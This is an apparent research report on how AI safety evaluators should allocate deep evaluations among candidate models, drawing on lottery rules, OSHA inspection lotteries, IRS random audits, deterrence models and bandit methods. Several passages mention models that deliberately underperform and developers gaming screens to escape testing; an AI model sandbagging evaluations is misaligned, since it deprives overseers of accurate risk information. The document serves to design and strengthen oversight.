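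The Swiss rule's result can depend on whether the evaluator records danger or safety. With one slot and two models whose danger intervals are 0 to 10 and 1 to 2, the line is at 5, so the first model always gets the test. The evaluator could instead reverse the scale and use the same rule to pick the safer model to leave untested. The intervals then become 0 to 10 and 8 to 9, the line is at 8.5, and the choice is a coin toss. Under MERIT, the choice is a coin toss in both cases.

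No rule can be perfectly smooth and always ex post valid. If the screen were almost exact, the intervals would hardly overlap, and validity would require strict ranking. A tiny change could then swap the last model selected with the first one rejected. With a slope of 1/4 in the six-model example, the Clipped Linear Lottery gives A only a 94 percent chance, so about one draw in eighteen skips A and selects a clearly less risky model. An evaluator can choose a steeper slope or require a larger gap before calling one model clearly riskier than another. It can also adjust the odds to rule out such draws, but then small changes may again cause jumps.

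### Where intervals for AI models could come from

How well the interval-based rules work depends on the intervals, and different methods can produce quite different intervals from the same results. If a model scores 7, 8, 6 and 9 on four hacking tests, its scores range from 6 to 9. But if the evaluator leaves out one test at a time and averages the other three, the averages range from 7 to 8.

Statistical models offer a more systematic method. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, shows how to use them to estimate each question's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes to a result. A draft guide from the American testing centre recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

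An evaluator can also build intervals for ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, do this by comparing every pair of models on the same test and correcting for the number of comparisons. If one of six models is significantly worse than one rival and significantly better than two, its interval runs from second to fourth. In simulations with tied models, these intervals contained the true ranks about 98 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, did so only about 66 percent of the time.

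Neuhof and Benjamini also predict a model's rank on a new test of the same general kind, which requires far more data. If the evaluator splits the permitted error equally between the two stages of their method, a useful 90 percent interval requires at least 39 tests. Few evaluators will have that many tests of one danger, and tests of known hacking methods may not resemble the next method.

### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

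Intervals are often too narrow because they leave out a source of error. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares the reasoning of models and people, put OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. The 95 percent lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile, after allowing for variation between runs, the small set of 37 questions and the few people tested. Variation between runs contributed the least of the three, so an interval based on repeated runs alone would have missed most of the uncertainty.

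More runs can make this worse by shrinking the interval around a biased score. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a narrow interval from its own method does not guarantee accuracy in the real world. If unsuitable software lowers model D's score by 2 points, its interval is 5 to 7 instead of 7 to 9, and the Swiss rule gives it no chance of selection. An evaluator who knows roughly how large such biases have been should widen the intervals to match.

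Wide intervals cause the opposite problem. The table applies the Swiss rule with two slots to the five candidates that scored between 63 and 78. The intervals are around the scores themselves, and the noise is again 5 points.

| Interval | 78 | 71 | 68 | 66 | 63 | Average score of tested models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (±3.4) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 73.8 |
| 80% (±6.4) | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 73.2 |
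| 95% (±9.8) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 69.2 |

Ranking would give an average of 74.5. With 95 percent intervals, the rule becomes an equal lottery, even though the top model is about 98 percent likely to be a better hacker than the bottom one. Two 95 percent intervals overlap until the scores are nearly 20 points apart, but a gap of 14 points is already significant at the 5 percent level. Testing the difference between each pair of models, as Neuhof and Benjamini do, avoids this mistake. An evaluator should also fix the interval width before it sees the scores, so that it can't pick one that favours a particular model.

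### Developers who widen their own intervals

A developer can make its model's risk look less certain by refusing a test. Suppose A's developer refuses one, and the evaluator widens A's interval to cover every value the missing result could have taken, which lowers the bottom from 8 to 6.5. A's chance of a slot drops from 100 percent to 67 percent under the Swiss rule and to 50 percent under MERIT. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 1/3, it drops to 90 percent, because A's midpoint falls by only 0.75.

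The evaluator can remove this incentive by treating a refused test as if it had produced the most worrying result. That could be unfair to a developer with a good reason to refuse, such as a legal restriction, but the penalty is only a greater chance of a deep evaluation. The rule doesn't help against a model that deliberately underperforms, because such a model can produce low, consistent scores on every test.

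### When a simpler rule is enough

With six candidates, an evaluator can see from the table of intervals that A should get a slot and that the unclear cases are B, C and D. It could rerun the screen on those three, which takes little work compared with a deep evaluation, and draw lots only if they remain close. This may improve the choice more than a better formula would. A coin toss between two models is also easier to explain to a developer than a 26 percent chance that depends on a slope.

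MERIT has other limitations for a small evaluator. It treats all deep evaluations as equally demanding, though one may take twice as long as another. It also doesn't account for how far two intervals overlap, so it treats B and D as indistinguishable even though B probably carries more risk. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that MERIT may be harder to interpret than the older rules.

The more complex rules make more sense when there are dozens of candidates, as there may be above the EU's compute threshold. Officials could not easily work out by hand which groups of ten models might be the riskiest of eighty, but software could do it in minutes. MERIT suits an evaluator that trusts the order of its intervals but not the distances between scores. The Clipped Linear Lottery suits an evaluator that has scores on a meaningful scale and wants to limit the influence of any single result. None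 of these rules gives E or F any chance of selection in the six-model example, so none would reveal a dangerous model that the screen had wrongly placed at the bottom.

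## What random inspections teach and deter

An evaluator has to test some low-scoring models to find a dangerous one that the screen has ranked at the bottom. Government inspectors face the same problem, and some agencies choose part of their inspections at random. Random inspections can show an agency what its usual targeting misses, and can discourage cheating by people who would otherwise expect no visit.

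### A lottery for workplace inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety in the United States, and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that came close to a threshold followed by a lottery:

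1. Each year it asked 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries how many injuries they had had in the previous year.
2. It put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list, and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list.
3. Each local office entered the number of workplaces on its primary list that it could inspect, and software picked that many at random.
4. An office that finished its primary list did the same with its secondary list.

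In 2008, for example, a workplace made the primary list if, per 100 full-time workers, it had reported at least 9 injuries that led to days off work, or at least 11 that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer. Within an office's list, a workplace just above the cutoff had the same chance of inspection as the worst one. The screen was also noisy. OSHA used injury rates that were two years old, and *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) reports a correlation of only 0.55 between rates in successive years among workplaces that were ever on a list.

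Because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, any later difference in injuries between those chosen and those passed over should be due to the inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the two groups across 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those causing days away from work) over the next five years, a 9 percent drop.

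The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. After four years, OSHA had inspected 78 percent of the workplaces it randomly selected and 28 percent of the comparison group. The selected workplaces had only about 3.5 percent fewer serious injuries than the comparison group, and Johnson and colleagues adjusted for the inspection rates in both groups to estimate the effect of an actual inspection. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, gives more weight to the analysis the researchers specified in advance. The estimated effect in that analysis was 0.8 injuries per inspection, or 4 percent, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The analysis covered one year fewer and did not adjust for inspections in the comparison group, so it probably understates the effect.

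The inspections look worthwhile even on the lower estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $54,000. Preventing 0.8 injuries would save about $43,000, though employers also had to pay for any improvements.

### How the lottery showed where to inspect

The lottery also produced the data for a better way of choosing workplaces. To compare targeting rules, Johnson and colleagues needed to estimate how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and how many an inspection would prevent. If OSHA had always inspected the worst workplaces, they would have had no similar uninspected workplaces for comparison.

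The researchers split the randomised sample in half and trained two programs on one half. One predicted injuries at workplaces that OSHA had not drawn, and the other estimated how much an inspection would reduce injuries at different kinds of workplace. Both used information such as industry, size, earlier injuries and complaints. The researchers then checked the predictions on the other half, and repeated the process with 250 different splits.

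OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where it expected the largest reduction. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. These figures are estimates, since OSHA did not try either rule.

Part of the gain probably came from predicting the number of injuries instead of the rate. Suppose one workplace has 1,000 workers and 50 serious injuries a year, and another has 50 workers and 6 serious injuries. The second ranks higher on OSHA's list because its rate is higher, at 12 per 100 workers compared with 5. But an inspection that prevents 9 percent of injuries would prevent 4.5 a year at the first workplace and about 0.5 at the second.

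A rule can look good in hindsight because it uses information that nobody had at the time. To check for this, Johnson and colleagues also trained their programs only on the lists from 2001 to 2006, and found similar gains when they applied them to the lists from 2007 to 2010.

A test is most useful where it will change the most, but in OSHA's case the level of danger was nearly as good a guide to where to inspect. An evaluator that can't estimate how each developer will respond may therefore lose little by ranking models on predicted total harm.

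### Workplaces that reported few injuries

OSHA's lottery covered only workplaces that reported high injury rates, so it could not show how many dangerous workplaces reported low ones. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many workplaces that comply with the rules, while they miss grave dangers elsewhere.

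OSHA had two partial remedies. Each year it added to its inspection lists some workplaces that had reported very low rates or had not answered the survey. It also checked the survey answers of a random sample of workplaces against their injury logs, and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers. Checking a log is much cheaper than inspecting a factory. An evaluator could similarly rerun the screen on a few randomly chosen low-scoring models, using its own software and a larger token budget. That would catch careless or dishonest scores, but not dangers the screen wasn't designed to detect.

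### Random audits of tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, picks roughly 15,000 tax returns a year at random from the whole population and audits them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and to build a secret score that helps it choose returns for its ordinary, narrower audits.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could both collect unpaid tax and estimate the total. It treated the returns that the IRS audited at random from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year, a simulated agency could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it learned the results a year later. The table shows the best version of each method. An audit "found nothing" if it changed the tax due by less than $200.

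| How the agency chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found nothing | Bias in the estimate of average unpaid tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| Highest predicted amount, with about a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| Random, with better odds for higher predictions | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |

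Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the bias by nearly two-thirds. Revenue fell by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. Choosing every audit at random would have reduced revenue by 71 percent.

The third method gives every return a known chance of an audit, then divides the amount found by that chance. If an audit finds $500 owed on a return with a one-in-ten chance, it counts as $5,000, because the return also represents nine similar ones that nobody audited. The estimate is right on average, but a single surprising audit can change it a lot. Its standard deviation was 31 percent of the true figure, compared with 15 percent when all 600 audits were random.

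Henderson and colleagues were surprised that auditing only the returns with the highest predictions raised the most revenue, because this rule might be expected to miss new kinds of evasion. The predictions were noisy enough that the rule still selected a variety of returns for the model to learn from. Noise in an AI screen could also add variety by occasionally giving a harmless-looking model a high score, but bias would not, because it lowers the same models' scores every year.

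Random selection also cannot reveal problems that an audit misses. The IRS adjusts its results to account for what its auditors miss. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, this adjustment nearly doubled the IRS's estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting in 2014 to 2016, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Deep evaluations of randomly chosen AI models would need a similar correction.

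### Why a cutoff can beat random audits

Economists have also studied how audits affect what people report. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the agency audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody else. They proved that for any random rule, some cutoff rule does at least as well.

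For example, suppose 80 of 100 taxpayers have high incomes and 20 have low ones. A high earner who claims a low income saves $1,000, but must pay it back plus a $1,000 fine if audited. Lying stops being profitable when the chance of an audit reaches one-half, so an agency that ignores the reports must audit 50 of the 100 taxpayers. An agency that audits every low report needs only 20 audits, because high earners then report truthfully and low earners gain nothing by overstating their income.

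The agency can do even better by auditing a random half of the low reports, which takes only 10 audits. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article, describes a more general result by the economists Kim Border and Joel Sobel. In their model, the most efficient system selects audits randomly, with a probability that falls as reported income rises. Reinganum and Wilde's result is therefore an argument against ignoring the reports, and it is compatible with choosing randomly among the suspicious ones.

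For AI models, low scores are the suspicious ones, because a developer that wants to avoid deep evaluation will try to make its model look weak. But a threshold sends evaluators to the high scorers. Many of those models are dangerous, so testing them makes sense, but it will not catch a developer that has lowered its model's score to stay under the threshold. Tax theory therefore supports testing some low scorers too, especially any with a score that looks too low for the model's size or its other results.

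The theory rests on assumptions that may fail for AI:

- *Commitment.* The agency announces its rule and keeps to it, even though all the people it audits turn out to be honest. An evaluator whose tests of low scorers find nothing for several years will be tempted to stop, and a developer that expects this has less to fear.
- *Accurate audits.* In the simplest models, an audit always reveals the true income. A deep evaluation can miss a danger.
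- *Indifference to risk.* Taxpayers care only about the average result. Most people dislike risk, so a smaller chance of an audit may be enough to deter them. A developer in a race with its competitors may be more willing to gamble.
- *Enforceable penalties.* A tax agency can collect what a cheat owes and add a fine, whereas many AI evaluators can only report what they find.

### Reserving a slot for low scorers

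A *random reserve* is a fixed share of slots that the evaluator assigns by lottery to models that ranking would pass over. Its immediate effect is that the evaluator finds fewer dangerous models. In the earlier example of 20 candidates, 4 of them dangerous, and 5 slots, about 37 percent of high scorers on the informative screen are dangerous, compared with just under 10 percent of low scorers (1.2 of 12.4). Moving one slot from a high scorer to a random low scorer reduces the average number of dangerous models found per round from 1.84 to 4 × 0.37 + 0.10 ≈ 1.57. That is a loss of 0.27 per round, or roughly one dangerous model every four rounds.

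If the screen is the misleading one from the same example, 26 percent of low scorers are dangerous, compared with 13 percent of high scorers, and the reserve raises the average from 0.65 to 0.78. An evaluator that cared only about the present round would need to be about two-thirds sure its screen was misleading for the reserve to be worthwhile. An evaluator that sure shouldn't be using the screen, so the case for a reserve depends on learning and deterrence.

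Learning is slow. If n random tests of low scorers find no danger, the 95 percent upper limit on the share that is dangerous is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Random tests of low scorers, all clean | Upper limit on the share that is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Ten clean tests are just enough to reject the misleading screen at the usual 5 percent level. They can't confirm that the low scorers are safe, because even the informative screen gives some dangerous models low scores, and ten tests would still all come back clean 36 percent of the time. If deep evaluation catches only 80 percent of dangerous models, the upper limit after ten clean tests on the share of low scorers that are dangerous rises from 26 to 32 percent.

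Whether this knowledge justifies reserving a slot depends on how much the evaluator already trusts its screen. Suppose the screen is either the informative one or the misleading one, and the evaluator can find out which only by running ten rounds with a reserve slot. If the screen is misleading, the evaluator will switch to testing low scorers first. An evaluator that starts out 50 percent sure that its screen is informative makes up for what it lost by reserving the slot within three further rounds, on average. One that starts out 90 percent sure needs about 36 further rounds, and will probably have replaced the screen by then. Learning about the screen therefore justifies a reserve mainly when the screen is new or unchecked.

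Even one dangerous model found among the low scorers may help the evaluator improve the screen by investigating why it missed that model. The token budget might have been too small, the software might have failed to read the answer format, or the screen might not have tested the relevant skill. Correcting the first two problems could change the scores of many other models with little effort.

### Does the threat of inspection change behaviour?

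Tax audits appear to change the behaviour of people who are audited and of some who never are. Alm, Jackson and McKee cite an analysis of American states from 1977 to 1986, which found that every dollar raised directly by audits was accompanied by another six dollars of revenue. That analysis compared states with different audit rates, but those states may have differed in other ways too. A Danish experiment by Kleven, Kreiner and Saez provides stronger evidence about people who have been audited. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of the filers and did not audit the rest. The audits made people significantly more likely to report higher incomes afterwards.

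Kleven and colleagues found high tax compliance overall but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. A lie is easy to catch when an employer or bank also reports the income. Similarly, an evaluator can run the screen itself instead of accepting the developer's results. This removes one opportunity to cheat without using up a deep-evaluation slot.

The OSHA evidence on the threat of inspection is less encouraging. Crossing the cutoff for either list raised a workplace's chance of inspection within about two years by roughly 30 percentage points. If the threat alone made employers more careful, uninspected workplaces just above the cutoff should have had fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it. Johnson and colleagues found no such difference, although their most precise comparison could not rule out a 4 or 5 percent fall in injuries. They also found no sign that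 employers adjusted their reported injuries to stay just under the cutoffs.

But employers had little chance to respond, because OSHA changed the cutoffs nearly every year, based them on old injury rates, and did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived. This made the system hard to manipulate, but it also left employers largely unaware of the threat of inspection. An evaluator that wants to deter gaming should announce that it tests some low scorers and roughly how many, but keep secret which ones until the draw.

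Actual inspections had some effect beyond the workplace OSHA visited. In their 2017 report, Johnson and colleagues found that over the following four years, an inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries by 2.2 percent at the same company's other workplaces, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same region. They detected no effect on other companies. If developers respond in the same way, a deep evaluation may improve how a company handles its other models but do little to its competitors. That would be a reason to spread reserve tests across developers.

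### What it takes to deter gaming

Suppose a developer gains G by making a dangerous model score low, for instance by avoiding a month's delay. If a deep evaluation exposes the manipulation, the developer loses L. With a probability q of being caught, gaming pays on average unless

qL > G, or L > G/q.

With one reserve slot among about 12 low scorers, q is 1/12, so a developer is deterred only if its loss from being caught is more than 12 times its gain from manipulation. If the deep evaluation would expose the manipulation only 80 percent of the time, the loss must be more than 15 times the gain. The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the reserve when the deep evaluation always exposes manipulation.

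| Reserve slots, out of 5 | Dangerous models found on average | Chance that a low scorer is tested | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 | None | No penalty is enough |
| 1 | 1.57 | About 1 in 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.30 | About 1 in 6 | 6 |

Some penalties could be that large. A developer that saves a month by gaming the screen might lose far more if it had to withdraw a product its customers already relied on. But if the worst penalty is a private letter asking for better safeguards, even two reserve slots will probably not deter anyone.

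The evaluator can lower the penalty needed for deterrence by weighting the draw toward suspicious models. Suppose 3 of the 12 low scorers look suspicious, perhaps because they do well on general programming but strangely badly on hacking. If each of them gets three tickets and each of the other nine gets one, a suspicious model has a 3 in 18, or one-in-six, chance of a test. The necessary penalty for those models falls from 12 to 6 times the gain, but for the other nine it rises to 18 times. Weighting helps if manipulated scores tend to look suspicious, and harms deterrence if developers learn to fake plausible scores.

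The evaluator can still estimate how many low scorers are dangerous if it records each model's chance of being inspected and counts each dangerous model it finds as 1 divided by that chance, as Henderson and colleagues did. A dangerous model with a one-in-six chance counts as 6, and one with a one-in-18 chance counts as 18. An estimate from a single draw can therefore only be 0, 6 or 18, so it is of little use until the evaluator combines many rounds.

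### Few models, and developers who can refuse

OSHA's lottery provided thousands of inspected workplaces and thousands of similar uninspected ones. No AI evaluator will have a sample of comparable size. Even in the tax simulation, an estimate based only on the random tenth of audits, about 60 a year, had a standard deviation of 37 percent. An evaluator with one reserve slot per round can at most discover that its screen has a serious flaw. It cannot collect enough data to train a program to find the models that would benefit most from testing.

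AI models also change faster than factories or tax returns. If an evaluator fills its slots twice a year and discards results after two years, it never has more than four usable reserve tests. Four clean tests leave an upper limit of 53 percent. Three institutes could pool 12 clean tests and lower the limit to 22 percent, but only if they used the same screen and drew from similar groups of models.

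The largest difference may be that AISI needs the developer's agreement to test a model, whereas an OSHA inspector arrives unannounced and a taxpayer cannot decline an audit. If one of 12 low-scoring models is dangerous and its developer refuses to take part, the evaluator can test only the 11 harmless ones, and will record a clean result however often it repeats the draw.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking developers to accept the reserve before anyone knows the scores, as part of the agreement that gives the evaluator early access. If a developer refuses after its model is drawn, the evaluator should publish the refusal as a missing result, since substituting a model from a more willing developer would bias the sample. Legal powers would help more. The EU's unit can demand access, but it is unclear whether random selection would satisfy the AI Act's conditions for an evaluation.

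## Splitting the budget between screening, number of models and depth

Testing a model, whether it was picked by rank or by lottery, takes staff time that could have gone into a better screen or a longer test of another model. The examples so far have fixed the number of slots in advance. In practice, an evaluator with, say, 60 staff-weeks must first decide how much of that time to use on improving the screen, then how many models to test, and then when to stop testing each one.

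### Paying for a better screen

A better screen raises the share of tested models that are dangerous, but leaves less time for testing them. If there are plenty of similar candidates, the number of dangerous models found is roughly proportional to the staff time spent on deep evaluation. Spending a fraction f of the budget on the screen then pays off if it multiplies the share of dangerous models among those tested by more than

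1 / (1 − f).

In the earlier example, where 4 of 20 candidates were dangerous, 23 percent of high scorers on the weak screen were dangerous, compared with 37 percent on the informative one. Replacing the weak screen with the informative one would be worth up to about 22 of the 60 staff-weeks. Raising the share of high scorers that are dangerous from 37 to 40 percent would be worth less than 5 staff-weeks. Both limits are higher if the evaluator can use the improved screen for several rounds.

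Repeating a screen doesn't reduce its bias, so rather than spend money on more runs, the evaluator will often do better to buy a larger token budget, better software or a second test that measures the danger more directly.

A similar choice comes up inside a deep evaluation, when a team has thousands of transcripts to grade. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, consider a cheap "weak rater", such as an automated judge, and an expensive "strong rater", such as a human expert. The weak rater grades everything, the strong rater grades a random share, and the differences between them correct the overall average. For a given budget, the most precise estimate comes from giving the strong rater a share of

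√[(cost of weak rating / cost of strong rating) × E / (V − E)],

where E is the average squared difference between the two ratings and V is the variance of the strong ratings. Suppose the judge costs 1 percent as much as the expert. If E is half of V, the expert should grade 10 percent of the transcripts. If E is 80 percent of V, the expert should grade 20 percent. Above about 99 percent, the judge is no help and the expert should grade everything the budget allows.

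If some transcripts are harder for the judge than others, the team can use the expert's time better by making each transcript's chance of an expert grade proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 100 percent. But the team can't know those errors until the expert has graded some transcripts, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call a "cold-start" problem. Their method estimates an average, so it can show how often a model gives harmful answers, but it isn't designed to find the worst one.

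### How many models to test

Suppose the screen is finished and all 60 staff-weeks are left. Each model needs 4 weeks of set-up, such as connecting it to the testing software and adapting the tasks. If a model is dangerous, the chance that t weeks of testing will reveal it is

1 − e^(−t/6).

Under this formula, each further week has about a 15 percent chance of exposing a danger that earlier weeks missed. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) notes that search theory often uses the same curve. The 6-week figure is only an illustration.

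If all the models are equally likely to be dangerous, the evaluator should maximise the sum of their detection probabilities.

| Models tested | Weeks of testing each | Chance of detecting a danger | Sum of the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 93% | 2.79 |
| 5 | 8 | 74% | 3.68 |
| 6 | 6 | 63% | 3.79 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 44% | 3.54 |
| 10 | 2 | 28% | 2.83 |

Six models is the best choice here. With three, the evaluator spends many weeks looking for dangers it has probably already found. With ten, set-up takes 40 of the 60 weeks. Choosing five instead of six makes little difference, so an evaluator doesn't need to know the curve exactly.

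The best number depends heavily on the cost of set-up.

| Set-up per model | Best number of models | Weeks of testing each | Sum of the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 14 | 3.3 | 5.90 |
| 2 weeks | 10 | 4 | 4.87 |
| 4 weeks | 6 | 6 | 3.79 |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 7 | 2.75 |

Cutting set-up from 4 weeks to 2 raises the total by 28 percent with no extra staff. Reusable software and standard access agreements with developers may therefore be worth more than another tester.

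The best length of test comes from maximising the chance of detection per staff-week, including set-up. If set-up takes s weeks, the best t satisfies

e^(t/6) = 1 + (s + t)/6.

For s = 4, this gives about 5.8 weeks. The equation does not include the total budget, so an evaluator whose budget doubles should test twice as many models for the same time each, as long as it has enough similar candidates. The number of dangers found is therefore roughly proportional to staff time.

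The curve may understate the value of depth. It assumes that the first week of testing is the most productive, but Charnock and colleagues found that short evaluations leave little time to design new tests. If a team must spend four weeks designing tests before it can detect a subtle danger, those weeks count as additional set-up, and the best number of models falls from six to four.

Depth is also worth more when someone will rely on a clean result. A model with a 37 percent chance of being dangerous still has an 18 percent chance after six clean weeks, compared with 4 percent after 16. The table counts only dangers found, which is the right measure if developers add safeguards only after an evaluation finds a danger. If a developer plans to remove safeguards after a clean result, six weeks may be too short.

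### Unequal risk

When some models are more likely to be dangerous, the evaluator should give them more time, but not all of it. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, sets out the standard solution. The searcher always puts the next unit of effort where it is most likely to succeed, so the chance of success from one more unit ends up equal everywhere the search has reached. With the curve above, model i should get

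6 × ln(p_i / p_j)

more weeks of testing than model j, where p is each model's probability of being dangerous. A model twice as likely to be dangerous gets about 4 extra weeks, however long the other test is.

Suppose two candidates each have a 40 percent chance of being dangerous and eight others each have a 10 percent chance. After allowing for set-up time, the best plan is to test four models: the two riskier ones for about 15 weeks each and two of the others for about 7 weeks each. On average, this finds 0.87 dangerous models. Testing six models for 6 weeks each, including both of the riskier ones, finds 0.76.

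But Hong shows that if the searcher's probability estimates are wrong, the plan that looks best can do worse than another plan at every moment of the search. If all ten models actually had a 16 percent chance of being dangerous, the evaluator would find an average of 0.51 dangerous models with the uneven four-model plan and 0.61 with the even six-model plan. The evaluator should therefore choose the uneven plan only if it thinks its estimates have more than about a 45 percent chance of being right. Hong also shows that when experts disagree, making a plan for each expert and combining the plans can work better than the common practice of averaging their probabilities and making one plan.

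Some models may also take more work to evaluate than others. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) considers a search for the one true answer among several possibilities, where each check is conclusive. Checking the possibilities in order of probability divided by the work required, highest first, takes the least work on average. If model X has a 30 percent chance of being the dangerous one and needs 10 staff-weeks, and model Y has a 20 percent chance and needs 5, Y should go first. The rule is only a rough guide for AI models, since several may be dangerous and a deep evaluation can miss a danger.

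### Allocating tests in stages

These plans fix every test's length in advance, while staged methods use early results to decide where to test next. The simplest staged method is *successive halving*. Suppose an evaluator can run 2,400 attempts at automated tasks across eight models. The evaluator gives each model 100 attempts and drops the worse half, gives the remaining four 200 more each and drops two, then gives the last two 400 more each. Those two get 700 attempts each in total, compared with 300 if the evaluator had divided the attempts evenly.

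*Optimal computing budget allocation*, which comes from research on computer simulations, adjusts the number of runs more finely. For any two models other than the current leader, the number of runs should be proportional to

(noise / gap to the leader)².

A model that is half as far behind the leader as another gets four times as many runs, because it is harder to tell apart from the leader. The evaluator uses a separate formula for the leader's runs and updates every model's number of runs as results arrive.

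Li, Fan and Hong (2024), in *Efficient Budget Allocation for Large-Scale LLM-Enabled Virtual Screening*, study the related problem of picking the top m options. Their method tests every option a few times, then keeps testing whichever m currently lead. It can do much better if it also keeps testing some options just outside the top m. An evaluator with four slots for deep evaluation might likewise repeat its screen on the top seven or eight models instead of only the top four.

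*Bandit* methods take their name from slot machines, which gamblers call one-armed bandits. Each model is a machine with an unknown payout, and the evaluator decides after every batch of questions which one to try next. A method called UCB-E picks the model with the highest value of

average score + √(a / number of questions answered),

where a controls how much the method explores. A model can come first because it has done well or because it has answered few questions.

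Two 2026 papers improve on this. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) predicts a model's unseen answers from patterns across models and questions, then uses real answers to correct the predictions' bias. This method needed up to 46 percent fewer model calls than UCB-E to identify the best model 95 percent of the time. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) calculates, for each model, how good the best alternative would have to be for further testing to stop being worth the cost. It first tests models that are cheap to test, look promising and have uncertain scores. The method often found a model almost as good as the best for 1 to 2 percent of the cost of testing everything.

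These savings depend on how easy the models are to tell apart, according to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026). Distinguishing models that perform similarly still takes many questions.

### Looking for danger instead of the best performer

Most of these methods look for the best performer. That is useful to a company choosing a model for its product, but a safety evaluator that found the model best at hacking and missed three other dangerous models would have failed. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) instead presents a method aimed at recovering the whole ranking. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) try to limit the largest error in any score by repeating the scores that vary most.

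The closest match to safety evaluation is the *thresholding bandit*, which tries to find every option above a fixed line. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass, whereas picking the top few is a contest. Their algorithm tries each option once. It then keeps choosing the option with the smallest value of

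√(number of tries) × (distance from the line + margin),

where the margin is the size of error that does not matter. Most of the effort goes to options near the line.

The table applies both aims to the five candidates that scored between 63 and 78. Suppose experts judge that dangerous hacking skill starts at a score of 70, and errors of less than a point do not matter. Each figure is the approximate share of further screening runs that a model should get, given these scores.

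| Aim | A (78) | B (71) | C (68) | D (66) | E (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best hacker | 37% | 31% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Find every model above 70 | 3% | 58% | 26% | 9% | 4% |

Model A needs few more runs under the second aim, because it is already well above the line. It still needs a deep evaluation if its developer will not act on the screening score alone.

Locatelli and colleagues count a single mistake about any option as a failure, so one model almost exactly at the threshold can use up most of the budget. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimises the expected number of mistakes, which gives less reason to keep testing a model that is too close to the threshold to classify. Neither method treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. An evaluator can correct for this by setting the threshold below the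 level it considers dangerous, or by clearing a model only when the upper end of its interval is below the threshold.

An evaluator also needs to set a minimum amount of testing before it drops any model, and to keep separate scores for each kind of danger. Successive halving can drop a model after 100 attempts because of a low average, but a model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 37 percent chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. Once the evaluator has proved a model dangerous, it should stop testing that model so its testers can move elsewhere. A bandit method would keep testing the strongest performer.

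In the six-model plan, if 37 percent of the models are dangerous, the evaluator finds 1.4 of them on average. Ending each of these models' tests as soon as the evaluator finds the danger saves about 3.5 staff-weeks per test, or 5 in total. The team may need some of that time to confirm the finding and check the developer's repairs.

Moving testers between models is also harder than moving computer runs. Setting up a new model takes weeks, and a developer may offer access for only a short period. Staged methods therefore suit the automated screen better than the deep evaluations.

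### When to stop an automated test

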